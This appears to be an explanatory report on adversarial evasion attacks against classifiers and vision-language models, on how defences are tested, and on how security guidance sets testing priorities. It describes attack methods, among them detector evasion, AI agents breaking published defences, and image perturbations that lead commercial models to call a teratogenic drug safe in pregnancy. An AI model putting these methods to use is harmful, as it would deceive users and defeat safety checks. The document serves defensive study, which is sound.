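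None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under targeted APGD. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four for almost every model.

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, in tests on two networks defended by k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack reduced one network's accuracy to 18.50%, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the other's to 0.16%. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a new kind of defence still needs an attack designed for it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a more recent tool, automatically checks for gradient masking before the attacks begin. The check was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but that figure does not measure how many cases it missed.

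### AttackBench and the quality of attacks

Testers usually take attacks from software libraries instead of writing their own, and the quality of these libraries varies far more than one might expect. *AttackBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of models. Cinà and colleagues describe its results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Every attack gets the same maximum number of queries, counting both predictions and gradient computations. For each image, the benchmark records the size of the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. These sizes give a curve of the lowest known robust accuracy at each perturbation size. An attack's optimality depends on how close its curve is to this one, with a score of 1 if they coincide. The attack's final score is its average optimality over all the networks.

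APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library but only 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Someone who tested a classifier with the weaker version could in good faith report a higher robust accuracy than they would have found with a proper implementation of the same attack.

The benchmark compares each attack with the best result so far, because nobody knows the true minimum. If a network masked its gradients well enough to defeat all 102 attacks, some of them would still score close to 1 on it. A high optimality score is a good reason to choose an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on an unusual defence.

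### Adversarial training

The defence that has best survived all this testing is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

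minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images. The developer reruns the attack after each update so that the model always trains against examples made for its current weights.

In a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst L∞ perturbation lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the three-input classifier with ε = 0.1, this reduction is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, which lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.05 and raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.67. Suppose an input value typically lies a distance m from the midpoint between the classes, on the correct class's side. With weight w, it adds |w|m to the score, but an attacker can subtract |w|ε. If m is smaller than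 ε, the classifier performs better under attack with w set to zero.

This also explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Many weak signals help the model classify ordinary inputs, and adversarial training makes it stop using them. In the tests by Croce and Hein, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.14% clean accuracy, whereas an ordinary network of the period reached about 95%. A robust ImageNet network reached 63.4%, compared with 78.0% for Inception v3, although the networks' different designs may explain some of that gap.

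Training also takes much longer. With seven PGD steps per image, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Developers can save time by using fewer or cruder steps, but then they risk training against a weak attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the method's progress. It tests models with AutoAttack and lowers a score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry at ε = 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the real training set. On ImageNet, with the smaller budget of 4/255, the leading models reached nearly 60% robust accuracy in 2024, up from 27.6% for the network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020.

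That is much better than the early CIFAR-10 network's 44.04%, and most of the clean accuracy has come back. But the best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of small, simple pictures after a change that people barely notice, even though ordinary accuracy on this task has long been close to perfect.

The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench shows why the leaderboard needs outside attacks. It is an adversarially trained network with an added component that suppresses small variations in its internal features. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 75.28%, enough for first place, but APGD with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%. RobustBench also records that a CIFAR-100 network with the same component fell from 44.78% to 42.25% after the further attack, slightly below the 42.66% of the leading network without the component.

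Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when testers attack leading models under several norms. The worst case is more relevant because an attacker can choose whichever norm works best.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does guarantee this for L2 changes up to a size it calculates for each input. It works with any base classifier f. To classify an input x, the defender adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the class that f predicts most often. The noise η is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for every input value.

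Let p_A be the probability that f assigns the noisy input to the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is called the certified radius. With two classes, or if the defender assumes the worst about the runner-up, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

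The proof relies on the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that choose class A with probability p_A around x, the one that loses its majority for A after the smallest change to x has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. If that boundary is a distance d from x, then p_A = Φ(d / σ), so d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The attacker must move x by d to tie the vote against this classifier, and by at least d against any other with the same p_A.

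The three-input classifier has such a boundary. With σ = 0.1, the noise gives its score a standard deviation of about 0.229. The score of 0.4 is 1.746 standard deviations above zero, so p_A is about 0.96 and R is 0.1 × 1.746, or about 0.175, which equals the L2 distance to the boundary found earlier. For a curved boundary, the certified radius is usually shorter than the real distance.

The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling and allow for error. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above about 0.993, which certifies a radius of 2.46σ. Getting the same class for all of 100,000 copies raises the certified radius only to 3.81σ, and takes 100,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A and the clean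 accuracy.

The guarantee is also much weaker for L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L∞ size of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that distance requires f to return the same class for about 99.98% of noisy copies. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against large perturbations.

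### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove, for a particular network and input, that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. One fast method computes the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the proof succeeds.

These ranges can be far too wide, because the method ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(x − 0.1, 0), and its score is h₁ − h₂. With x = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the input lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The score is then always 0.1, so the prediction never changes. But the method computes a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for h₁ and 0.1 to 0.7 for h₂, which gives a range of −0.5 to 0.7 for the score, so it can't prove that the input is safe. With ε = 0.01, the lowest score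 it computes is 0.08, and the proof succeeds.

An exact method has to split the problem into cases, according to whether each unit outputs zero or a positive value. If n units could do either, there may be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. Clever searches can rule out many cases at once, but large networks remain difficult. Developers can also train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

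The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and provably safe is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, so the two together can narrow the range for the true value. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between these figures, which leaves only about 64 of the 10,000 test digits unsettled. No comparable result exists for the large image classifiers in everyday use. A proof also covers only the stated budget, so a proof for small L∞ changes does not cover an attack that adds a sticker.

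### Why detection is hard

Attackers can also evade a detector built to reject adversarial examples, because the detector is itself a classifier, with the classes "normal" and "adversarial". An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it and the original classifier at once just by adding the detector's score to the loss.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was a detector that added random noise to each input and checked how much the logits changed. Its developers had noticed that standard attacks leave traces. PGD produces examples with abnormally high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise reverses the misclassification. The detector reportedly caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

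To avoid both traces, Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and looked for a perturbation that made the logits of the altered image match it:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

Here z is the full list of logits. The detection rate fell to 17%, and to 10% for a supposedly stronger version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their examples and flagged ordinary images more often than adversarial ones.

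Combining detectors doesn't help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combined defences and defeated all of them with small perturbations. Some adversarial examples designed for one detector also evaded others.

False alarms limit detectors even when attackers don't adapt. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 inputs, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one real one, so whoever checks the alarms will soon learn to ignore them. A robust classifier avoids this problem because it can classify an altered input correctly without having to detect the alteration.

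### AI agents that attack defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. Each agent gets the paper and code for an image-classifier defence and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it. The score is easy to check because it depends only on how many of the altered images the defended classifier gets wrong.

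To build the benchmark, the researchers searched 612,495 papers and chose 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be as clear as possible.

The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course versions but only 37% of the originals. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model on the originals, broke 30% of them. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions, close to Opus 4's 79%, but only 13% of the originals. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from working with untidy research code, not from understanding the defence. In tests for an earlier version of the paper, giving the agents a published attack on the same defence hardly helped.

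A successful attack may reflect a simplified implementation or poorly chosen settings, so it doesn't prove that the defence itself is broken. The scores date from 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so 37% probably understates what they can do now.

Research on language models also supports testing defences with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used them to break twelve defences. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attacks stronger than the published ones, and the paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. For image classifiers, this automation would let developers without a specialist run adaptive tests, but it would also help attackers.

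## Why the priority depends on whether the system classifies

Even with help from AI agents, a thorough evasion test takes expertise and computing time, so a security team first has to decide whether its system needs one. Published guidance usually bases this decision on the type of system, but guides differ on which types need testing.

### What the guidance says

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* lists questions for working out which threats apply to a system. One is whether the organisation uses the model for a classification task, such as detecting spam or fraud. If so, the organisation should consider evasion, which OWASP describes here as fooling the model with data, not with instructions. The question covers generative AI as well as predictive AI (models that output a class, score or forecast). OWASP adds that the risk of an evasion attack may be acceptable, so a "yes" doesn't by itself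 make testing urgent.

Prompt injection is a separate threat, and its relevance depends on whether the model is generative. A bank that uses a large language model to detect fraud would therefore have to consider both evasion and prompt injection. OWASP also advises organisations that train a model exposed to evasion to consider model theft, even if the model isn't valuable intellectual property, since an attacker could use a copy to prepare evasion attacks.

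OWASP's *AI security testing* lists some key threats to test for, grouped by type of system:

- for predictive AI, evasion, theft of the model, and poisoning;
- for generative AI, prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, and unsafe handling of the model's output;
- for AI agents, further threats such as hijacked goals and unauthorised use of tools.

Evasion comes first in the predictive list, but these lists are not rankings, and OWASP doesn't say that evasion matters more than poisoning. It urges testers to look beyond the lists to all the threats in its catalogue.

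NIST's 2025 taxonomy also separates attacks by type of system. In their index, Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only under predictive AI, prompt injection only under generative AI, and several kinds of poisoning under both. They are less strict in the text, where they mention that generative models can do predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and include an attack on chatbots as one example of evasion. They don't recommend how much risk to accept because they consider that too dependent on the application.

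In November 2024, HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, launched a certification for AI systems. Its specification covers 13 threats and lists the kinds of AI each one applies to. According to HITRUST (2024), evasion applies to predictive and rule-based systems but not to generative ones, and prompt injection applies only to generative ones. Rule-based systems follow rules that people wrote, and attackers can evade those rules too. For example, if a bank holds every transfer of £10,000 or more for review, a fraudster can avoid review by sending £9,999.

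Despite HITRUST's exclusion of generative systems, they may still get some protection against evasion, because they have to meet all 36 basic requirements for predictive systems, plus five of their own.

Going only by the type of system, the guides would give these answers to the question of whether evasion is relevant:

| System | OWASP, question | OWASP, threat lists | Vassilev and colleagues, index | HITRUST |
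|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network that detects spam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network that predicts prices | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large language model that detects spam | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Large language model that summarises reports | No | No | No | No |

The guides agree on the first and last rows, which probably cover most systems. They disagree on the middle rows because OWASP asks what the organisation uses the model for, while the others mostly go by the type of model.

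### Reasons for the rule

One argument for singling out classifiers is that they choose from a fixed set of answers, so their errors are clear-cut. A tester can count how many altered spam messages the filter lets through. A summary of a long report has no single correct version, so someone has to judge whether each change in wording matters. In its advice on prompt injection, OWASP says that simple search patterns can't detect some harmful outputs, which a person or another generative model has to assess. It also recommends running such tests several times, because a model may respond differently to the same input.

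This makes classifiers easier to test, but it doesn't make attacks on them more likely or more harmful. A misleading summary of a contract could cost a company far more than a missed spam message.

A second argument is that an action often depends directly on the label. A mail server delivers a message, a bank releases a payment or a camera system opens a door, usually without anyone checking the decision first. OWASP says that triggered actions typically increase the impact of an attack, and its examples range from adding a database entry to closing a watertight door on a ship. But its question about actions is a separate one that applies equally to language-model agents. A classifier that only advises a doctor can do less direct harm than an agent that can send emails and delete files. Automation is therefore a good reason to test any system that has it, which includes many generative systems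 and excludes many classifiers.

The best argument for the rule is that an attacker only has to get the input across one boundary. The three-input classifier gives the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 0.4, and an L∞ change of ε can lower that score by 3.5ε. If the score were a price estimate, a change of 0.01 would lower it by 0.035, and a change of 0.1 would lower it by 0.35. Neither change alters the classifier's answer, but a change of 0.115 lowers the score to just below zero and switches the answer from class 1 to class 0.

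Classification gives some protection against small changes when an input is far from the decision boundary, but makes them much more serious when it is close. If a bank only narrowly rejects a fraudster's payment, the fraudster needs to change very little to get the full benefit of an approval.

Language models are also classifiers in a formal sense. At each step, they give every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands a probability, and use these probabilities to pick the next one. But an attacker who wants a particular long answer has to influence many of these choices. If the attack had a 90% chance of producing each of 20 required tokens, independently of the others, it would produce all 20 only about 12% of the time. When the answer is a single "yes" or "no", the attacker needs only one token. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on the length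 and freedom of the answer, which depend more on the task than on the type of model.

Generative systems also tend to be easier to attack in other ways. Someone who can write a plain instruction and have the model follow it doesn't need to search for a tiny perturbation. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, has tested more than 100 generative products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods such as hand-written prompts often work as well as gradient attacks or better.

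Some of the weaknesses the team found were in ordinary software rather than in the models. In one video-processing product, for example, an outdated software component let an attacker use a malicious video file to reach internal resources. This experience is a good reason to start with prompts and ordinary software flaws when testing a generative product. But the paper doesn't compare success rates for the two kinds of attack, so the team's experience is little evidence of how often evasion would have succeeded.

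Attackers prefer simple methods against classifiers too. In a study of real phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers used basic image edits, not optimised perturbations. But a classifier that only processes images has no instructions to override, so even the simplest attack through its input has to change the data it classifies, which makes it an evasion attack.

### Predicting numbers

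OWASP's example of a failed evasion test uses a regression model, although a strict reading of OWASP's question would exclude models that predict a number, such as a price or an age. The model in the example estimates a horse's age from a photograph. Images that testers prepared on a surrogate also misled the real model, and one of the errors would have caused unacceptable harm.

PGD works on regression models with hardly any adjustment, because the attacker can follow the gradient of the estimate and push it up or down. The difficulty is deciding when the attack has succeeded. If y is the true value, a tester can choose a tolerance τ and count an altered input as a success when

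|f(x + δ) − y| > τ

Suppose a dealer wants to sell a 15-year-old horse as a younger one, and the tester sets the tolerance τ at three years. An estimate of 14 doesn't count as a successful attack, but an estimate of 8 does. The tolerance in effect divides the model's answers into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. The tester should base it on the consequences of an error, since the model would look secure with a tolerance of ten years and very vulnerable with a tolerance of one month.

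Many organisations turn a regression model's output into a class. A bank may predict the probability that a borrower will default and reject every application above 5%. An applicant at 5.2% then has the same opportunity to reverse the decision with a small change to the input as someone just on the wrong side of any other classifier's boundary. The evasion test is still needed even if the developers describe the model as regression.

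### Detectors and speech recognition

Object detectors assign a class to everything they find, so the answer to OWASP's question is yes, but the team may then test only for wrong classes. A detector can also miss an object or report one that isn't there, as in the attacks on commercial cars, or it can put a real one in the wrong place. A car that recognises a pedestrian but locates them two metres too far to the left could still hit them.

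Vassilev and colleagues describe object detectors as harder to attack than image classifiers, because the attacker has to change the classification in several candidate regions of different sizes. This is a reason to expect the same sticker to fool a detector less often than a classifier, but testing a detector in a car may still be a higher priority than testing an easier target whose mistakes do no damage.

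Speech recognition doesn't fit the rule so well, because the output is free text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack by Carlini and Wagner that slightly changed a recording so that the system transcribed it as any text the attackers chose. Each recording still has a correct transcript, so the error is as definite as a wrong label. When deciding whether an evasion test makes sense, it seems more useful to ask whether each input has a correct answer than whether the possible answers form a fixed list.

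### Language models as classifiers

An organisation can turn a large language model into a spam filter by giving it an email, asking whether it is spam and accepting only "yes" or "no". If both answers are single tokens, the decision depends on the gap between their logits, as in any classifier with two classes. A spammer can look for synonyms, misspellings or harmless extra sentences that raise the "no" logit above the "yes" logit. They can also instruct the model to answer "no", which would be prompt injection.

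Limiting the model to two answers prevents injected instructions from making it reveal secrets or send messages of its own. But the spammer only needs the model to answer "no", which it can still do. Defences that look for instructions also won't stop a reworded advertisement that contains none, so the filter needs to be tested against both injected instructions and rewording.

The same applies to recruitment. Among its examples of who can be certified, HITRUST describes an online job board whose staff upload every résumé by hand to a language model to decide whether the candidate should proceed. The job board couldn't be certified because of the manual uploads, but a company that built the model into its software could. HITRUST's threat table would then point that company to prompt injection, not evasion.

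OWASP also uses a résumé as an example of untrusted text that might contain injected instructions. But an unqualified applicant could instead reword their work history until the model accepts it, without including any instructions. If their qualifications are the same and still fall short, the correct decision hasn't changed and the new wording is an adversarial example. Focusing on the task, as OWASP's question does, is the better choice here because it would identify this case.

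It is less clear how easily an attacker could do this to a current language model. We can't tell from the spam test by Hummel and colleagues, because they used a small model trained specifically to classify.

### Classifiers inside larger products

A product can also contain classifiers that its users never see. OWASP gives the example of a product that handles a single request with a hosted general-purpose model, a separate classifier and an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. OWASP recommends recording who is responsible for each component instead of giving the whole product one label.

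It also makes sense to ask whether each component of a system classifies. An online shop's assistant might use a language model to write replies and a small classifier to decide which complaints qualify for an automatic refund. If the shop treats the assistant as one generative system, it may test the replies thoroughly and never test the refund classifier. Safety filters are another common example of classifiers within generative products, and OWASP regards testing them with varied inputs as essentially an evasion test.

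### Models that read images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, are the most serious challenge to a rule that excludes generative AI. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed that an old kind of transfer attack works on several commercial models. They ran PGD on a group of publicly available CLIP models until those models' internal representation of the altered image was close to that of a different image or phrase. They then gave the altered image to commercial models whose weights they didn't know. Most tests used an L∞ budget of 8/255.

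Zhang and colleagues distinguish this attack from prompt injection because the model follows its developer's rules throughout. It answers honestly, but about something other than what the user sees. They call the result "AI authority laundering" because a person who trusts the model may accept the attacker's false claim as the model's independent judgement.

In one experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news". They asked each of six models five times per photograph whether the event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 images, and asked four models to name the person. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both refuse to identify people in images.

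| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the real person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemini (a different version in each test) | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |

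In the identity results, hiding who someone is (an untargeted attack) was much easier than making the model name a particular other person (a targeted attack), which is the usual pattern. The criterion for success in the middle column is also lenient, since a model that names nobody counts as fooled.

The results for historical events are less precise, because they come from only eight photographs and the main comparison has no matching figures for the unaltered versions. Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was fooled in the majority of cases, but Qwen's rate was slightly below half. The differences between models are still large enough that a company choosing one to check photographs would have good reason to test several.

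The attack also changed shopping advice. When the researchers showed the models a $50 watch and a $440 one, every model recommended the $440 watch. After they altered the picture of the $50 watch to resemble a $10,000 luxury model, every model recommended the $50 watch instead. A seller who controls a product photograph would have an obvious reason to try this.

In a more dangerous example, the researchers started with a photograph of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. They altered the photograph to resemble one of a prenatal supplement and asked six models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five answered yes every time, and only Gemini identified the medicine and gave a warning. The attack required a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, because the models could otherwise read the name on the box.

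Readable text was a problem for the attackers elsewhere too. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but failed if the user asked specifically what the article said. Long answers can also reveal the attack. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes, it praised them as a well-known brand, a mismatch that an attentive user would have noticed.

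The attack can't make a model produce arbitrary output, because it changes only the image input. In one test, the researchers used a headline about a billionaire's death and altered the image to resemble a photograph of a famous businessman. When they asked about the death, Grok rejected the story because it found no other reports. When they asked only who was in the picture, it identified him as the businessman, and a reader could easily combine that answer with the headline.

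Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, since an attacker could try many altered images in private and publish only those that work. That is reasonable for a determined attacker, but the researchers chose suitable images by hand, so the rates may be too high for an attacker who has to use one particular photograph. The perturbations were sometimes visible at high resolution, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released models that these tests don't cover.

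Even so, the results weaken the argument that attackers of generative systems always have an easier option than evasion. Earlier research had found that image perturbations meant to make a model follow instructions or break its rules transfer unreliably between models. Perturbations that make a model misrecognise an image transfer much more reliably, and the new results fit that pattern. An attacker who wants a false answer about a picture may therefore find evasion easier than a hidden instruction, at least if the picture has to look normal.

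In most of these tests, the user asked an open-ended model a closed question, such as whether a photograph was real, who was in it or which watch to buy. OWASP's question would cover these uses if the developer thought of them as classification. But users of a general-purpose assistant choose the task with each prompt, so the developer can't give one yes-or-no answer for the whole product. Developers would be safer assuming that any assistant that accepts images will sometimes act as an image classifier.

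### A legal duty based on risk

The European Union's AI Act requires protection from evasion based on whether a system is "high-risk", not whether it classifies. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err, and the article mentions adversarial examples and model evasion. Most of the Act's obligations fall on high-risk systems, according to HITRUST.

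Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and many safety components in regulated products. A résumé screener can therefore come under Article 15 whether it produces a label, a score or a written assessment. A spam filter normally doesn't come under it, although spammers have been attacking such filters for more than twenty years.

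The Act's creditworthiness category also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, although fraud detection is one of OWASP's two examples of classification tasks where evasion needs considering. The difference makes sense because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while OWASP's guidance also covers an organisation's own losses. A bank that loses money when fraudsters evade its detector has a reason to test it, whatever the law requires.

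Article 15 doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. European technical standards are supposed to provide more detail, and OWASP has contributed 70 pages to one of them, prEN 18282. OWASP's advice on evasion may therefore influence how companies test high-risk systems, including those that don't classify.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 15 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Whether the duty already applies to a particular system depends on whether, and in what form, that proposal became law.

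## Which classifiers to test first, and how deeply

A company may run dozens of classifiers, all of them candidates for evasion testing. To prioritize them, a security team has to work out who would want each classifier to make a mistake and how much harm the mistake would do.

OWASP recommends estimating the likelihood and impact of each attack and starting with the risks that are high on both. Its factors for likelihood include the attackers' motive, number, access, skills and budget, the chance that they get caught, and any record of earlier attempts. For evasion, the most useful questions are:

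- What does anyone gain if the classifier makes a mistake? The usual answer is money, but a competitor or a disgruntled employee may have other reasons.
- Does that person control the input? A fraudster chooses the amount of a payment but can't edit the bank's record of earlier ones.
- Can they study the model or a similar one? They may be able to download it, buy a product that contains it, or send it test inputs.
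- How much harm does one mistake do?
- What happens between the decision and the harm? A person or a second system may catch the mistake in time.

It makes more sense to multiply the answers than to add them up. Suppose attackers make N attempts a year, a share p of them fool the classifier, later checks catch a share r of those, and each remaining mistake costs H. The expected loss per year is

N · p · (1 − r) · H

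The figures in this example are invented. A spam filter faces a million attempts and misses 5% of them. Nothing catches those later, and each costs the reader five pence of time, for a total of £2,500. A malware detector faces 2,000 attempts and also misses 5%, but other software stops four fifths of those. The remaining 20 infections cost £20,000 each, or £400,000 in total. Halving the miss rate p would save £1,250 on spam and £200,000 on malware. If nobody attacks a third classifier, N is zero and its robustness makes no difference.

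An evasion test measures only p, so the team has to estimate the other three numbers to decide whether the test is worth running. Averaging also understates how serious rare disasters are. A car maker can't treat one fatal crash in ten years as a small yearly loss, so a very large H is a reason to test even when N is close to zero.

### A spam filter and a skin-disease classifier

OWASP compares two classifiers to show why motive matters. A spammer profits when a filter lets a message through, and can add whatever words help. A patient who has a rash photographed wants the correct diagnosis, and could hardly change the picture except by painting their skin. The skin classifier may be just as easy to fool, and its mistakes may be much more serious, but they are an ordinary accuracy problem if nobody is trying to cause them.

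That changes when a diagnosis is worth money. In OWASP's variation on the example, the patient fakes a skin disease to claim compensation for something they ate at a restaurant. This would be a targeted attack. The patient has to fake the rash with make-up if a nurse takes the picture, but a patient who uploads the picture from their own phone controls every pixel and could use a surrogate model to prepare the image.

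A claimant could also upload a picture of someone else's rash. The classifier would label the picture correctly, so adversarial training would not help. Whoever pays the claims would have to check where the picture came from. A tester who went straight to PGD would miss this problem.

A clinic may have a motive as well as the patient. If it charges for each treatment, it could profit from false diagnoses, and it handles the image files. The team should therefore consider everyone who can alter the input before it reaches the model.

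Here is how the questions apply to these two classifiers and two others:

| | Spam filter | Skin-disease classifier | Malware detector | Traffic-sign reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's gain | Little per message, but over huge numbers | None for most patients, money for a false claimant | Ransom, stolen data or control of a computer | Disruption or attention, rarely money |
| Control of the input | Nearly all the text | The skin, or every pixel of an uploaded picture | The whole file, if it still runs | A sticker or poster, but not the light or distance |
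| Access to the model | Test messages to their own account | Few attempts at a clinic, more through an app | Often a copy of the product | The same type of car, or a public detector |
| Harm from one mistake | A nuisance, unless it is a phishing message | Wrong treatment or a false payment | Possibly a whole company network | Possibly a crash |
| Later checks | The reader | Usually a doctor | Software that monitors running programs | The driver, maps and the car's memory of signs |
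| Priority | Medium | Low, but medium for claims | High | High if the car acts without the driver |

The priorities are judgements, and details of a particular system can easily change them. For example, testing is less urgent for a sign reader that only displays the speed limit on the dashboard, and more urgent for a spam filter that has to protect staff from phishing.

Other layers of defence can also lower the priority of testing a classifier. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) includes a case study of Facebook's spam defences, which have four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth classifies the content of a post. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't know which layer caught it, and Facebook may respond differently to the same post another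 time. The spammer therefore has to get past more than the content classifier, and learns very little from each failed attempt.

### What real attackers have done

Records of real attacks should also influence the order of testing, but there aren't many. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

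Researchers looked at the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to compare web pages with the brands that phishers imitate. When its result for a page is uncertain, the detector passes the page to a human analyst. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed on 9,174. Two of the researchers went through these by hand, looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had found 100. By then they had looked at about 4,600 pages, so roughly 2% qualified. Most of the others had been passed on because they contained something new to the detector, such as a redesigned logo.

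The tactics on the 100 pages took little effort. 25 pages showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, and 20 used cropping. Others stretched the logo or left out the name, and some combined several tactics. Many of the changes stop text-recognition software from reading the company's name, a tactic phishers have used for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably didn't compute gradients, though they admit that nobody can be certain from the finished page. Evasion tactics are also hard to tell from carelessness, since a blurred logo may just be a bad copy. A bigger limitation is that they saw only the pages the detector was unsure about. If an attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would never have reached the analysts, and attacks like PGD tend to produce confident mistakes. The study is therefore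 weak evidence that sophisticated tactics are rare, though it is good evidence that simple ones are common.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation by examining pages that detectors had missed outright. They ran published detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages, then reviewed 1,000 misses by hand for each of six detectors. Four of the six rely on logos. For three of these, 55.5% to 76% of the misses involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo or a new background. For the fourth, PhishZoo, the figure was 35.1%.

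Some of these differences were probably not deliberate. For PhishIntention and Phishpedia, the most common difference was an outdated logo, which may only mean that the phisher copied an old page. When the researchers added more versions of the logos to Phishpedia's reference list, its detection rate for brands on the list rose from 74.46% to 87.97%. A team that uses Phishpedia should update the list before it considers adversarial training.

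The pages in the remaining misses looked much like the real ones. Ji and colleagues suspect that some attackers deliberately kept their logos just below the detectors' similarity thresholds. For Phishpedia, 190 of the 206 logos they examined scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. That isn't strong evidence, because every missed logo has to score below the threshold and this range is wide.

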